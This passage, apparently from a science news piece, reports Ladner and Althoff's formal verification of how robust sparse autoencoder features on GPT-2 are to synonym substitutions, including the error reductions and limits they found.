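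Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced its largest possible error by about 90%. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would remain among the strongest after the synonym changes. They attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym. They also had to check each layer separately, because current verification programs can't handle the whole model.
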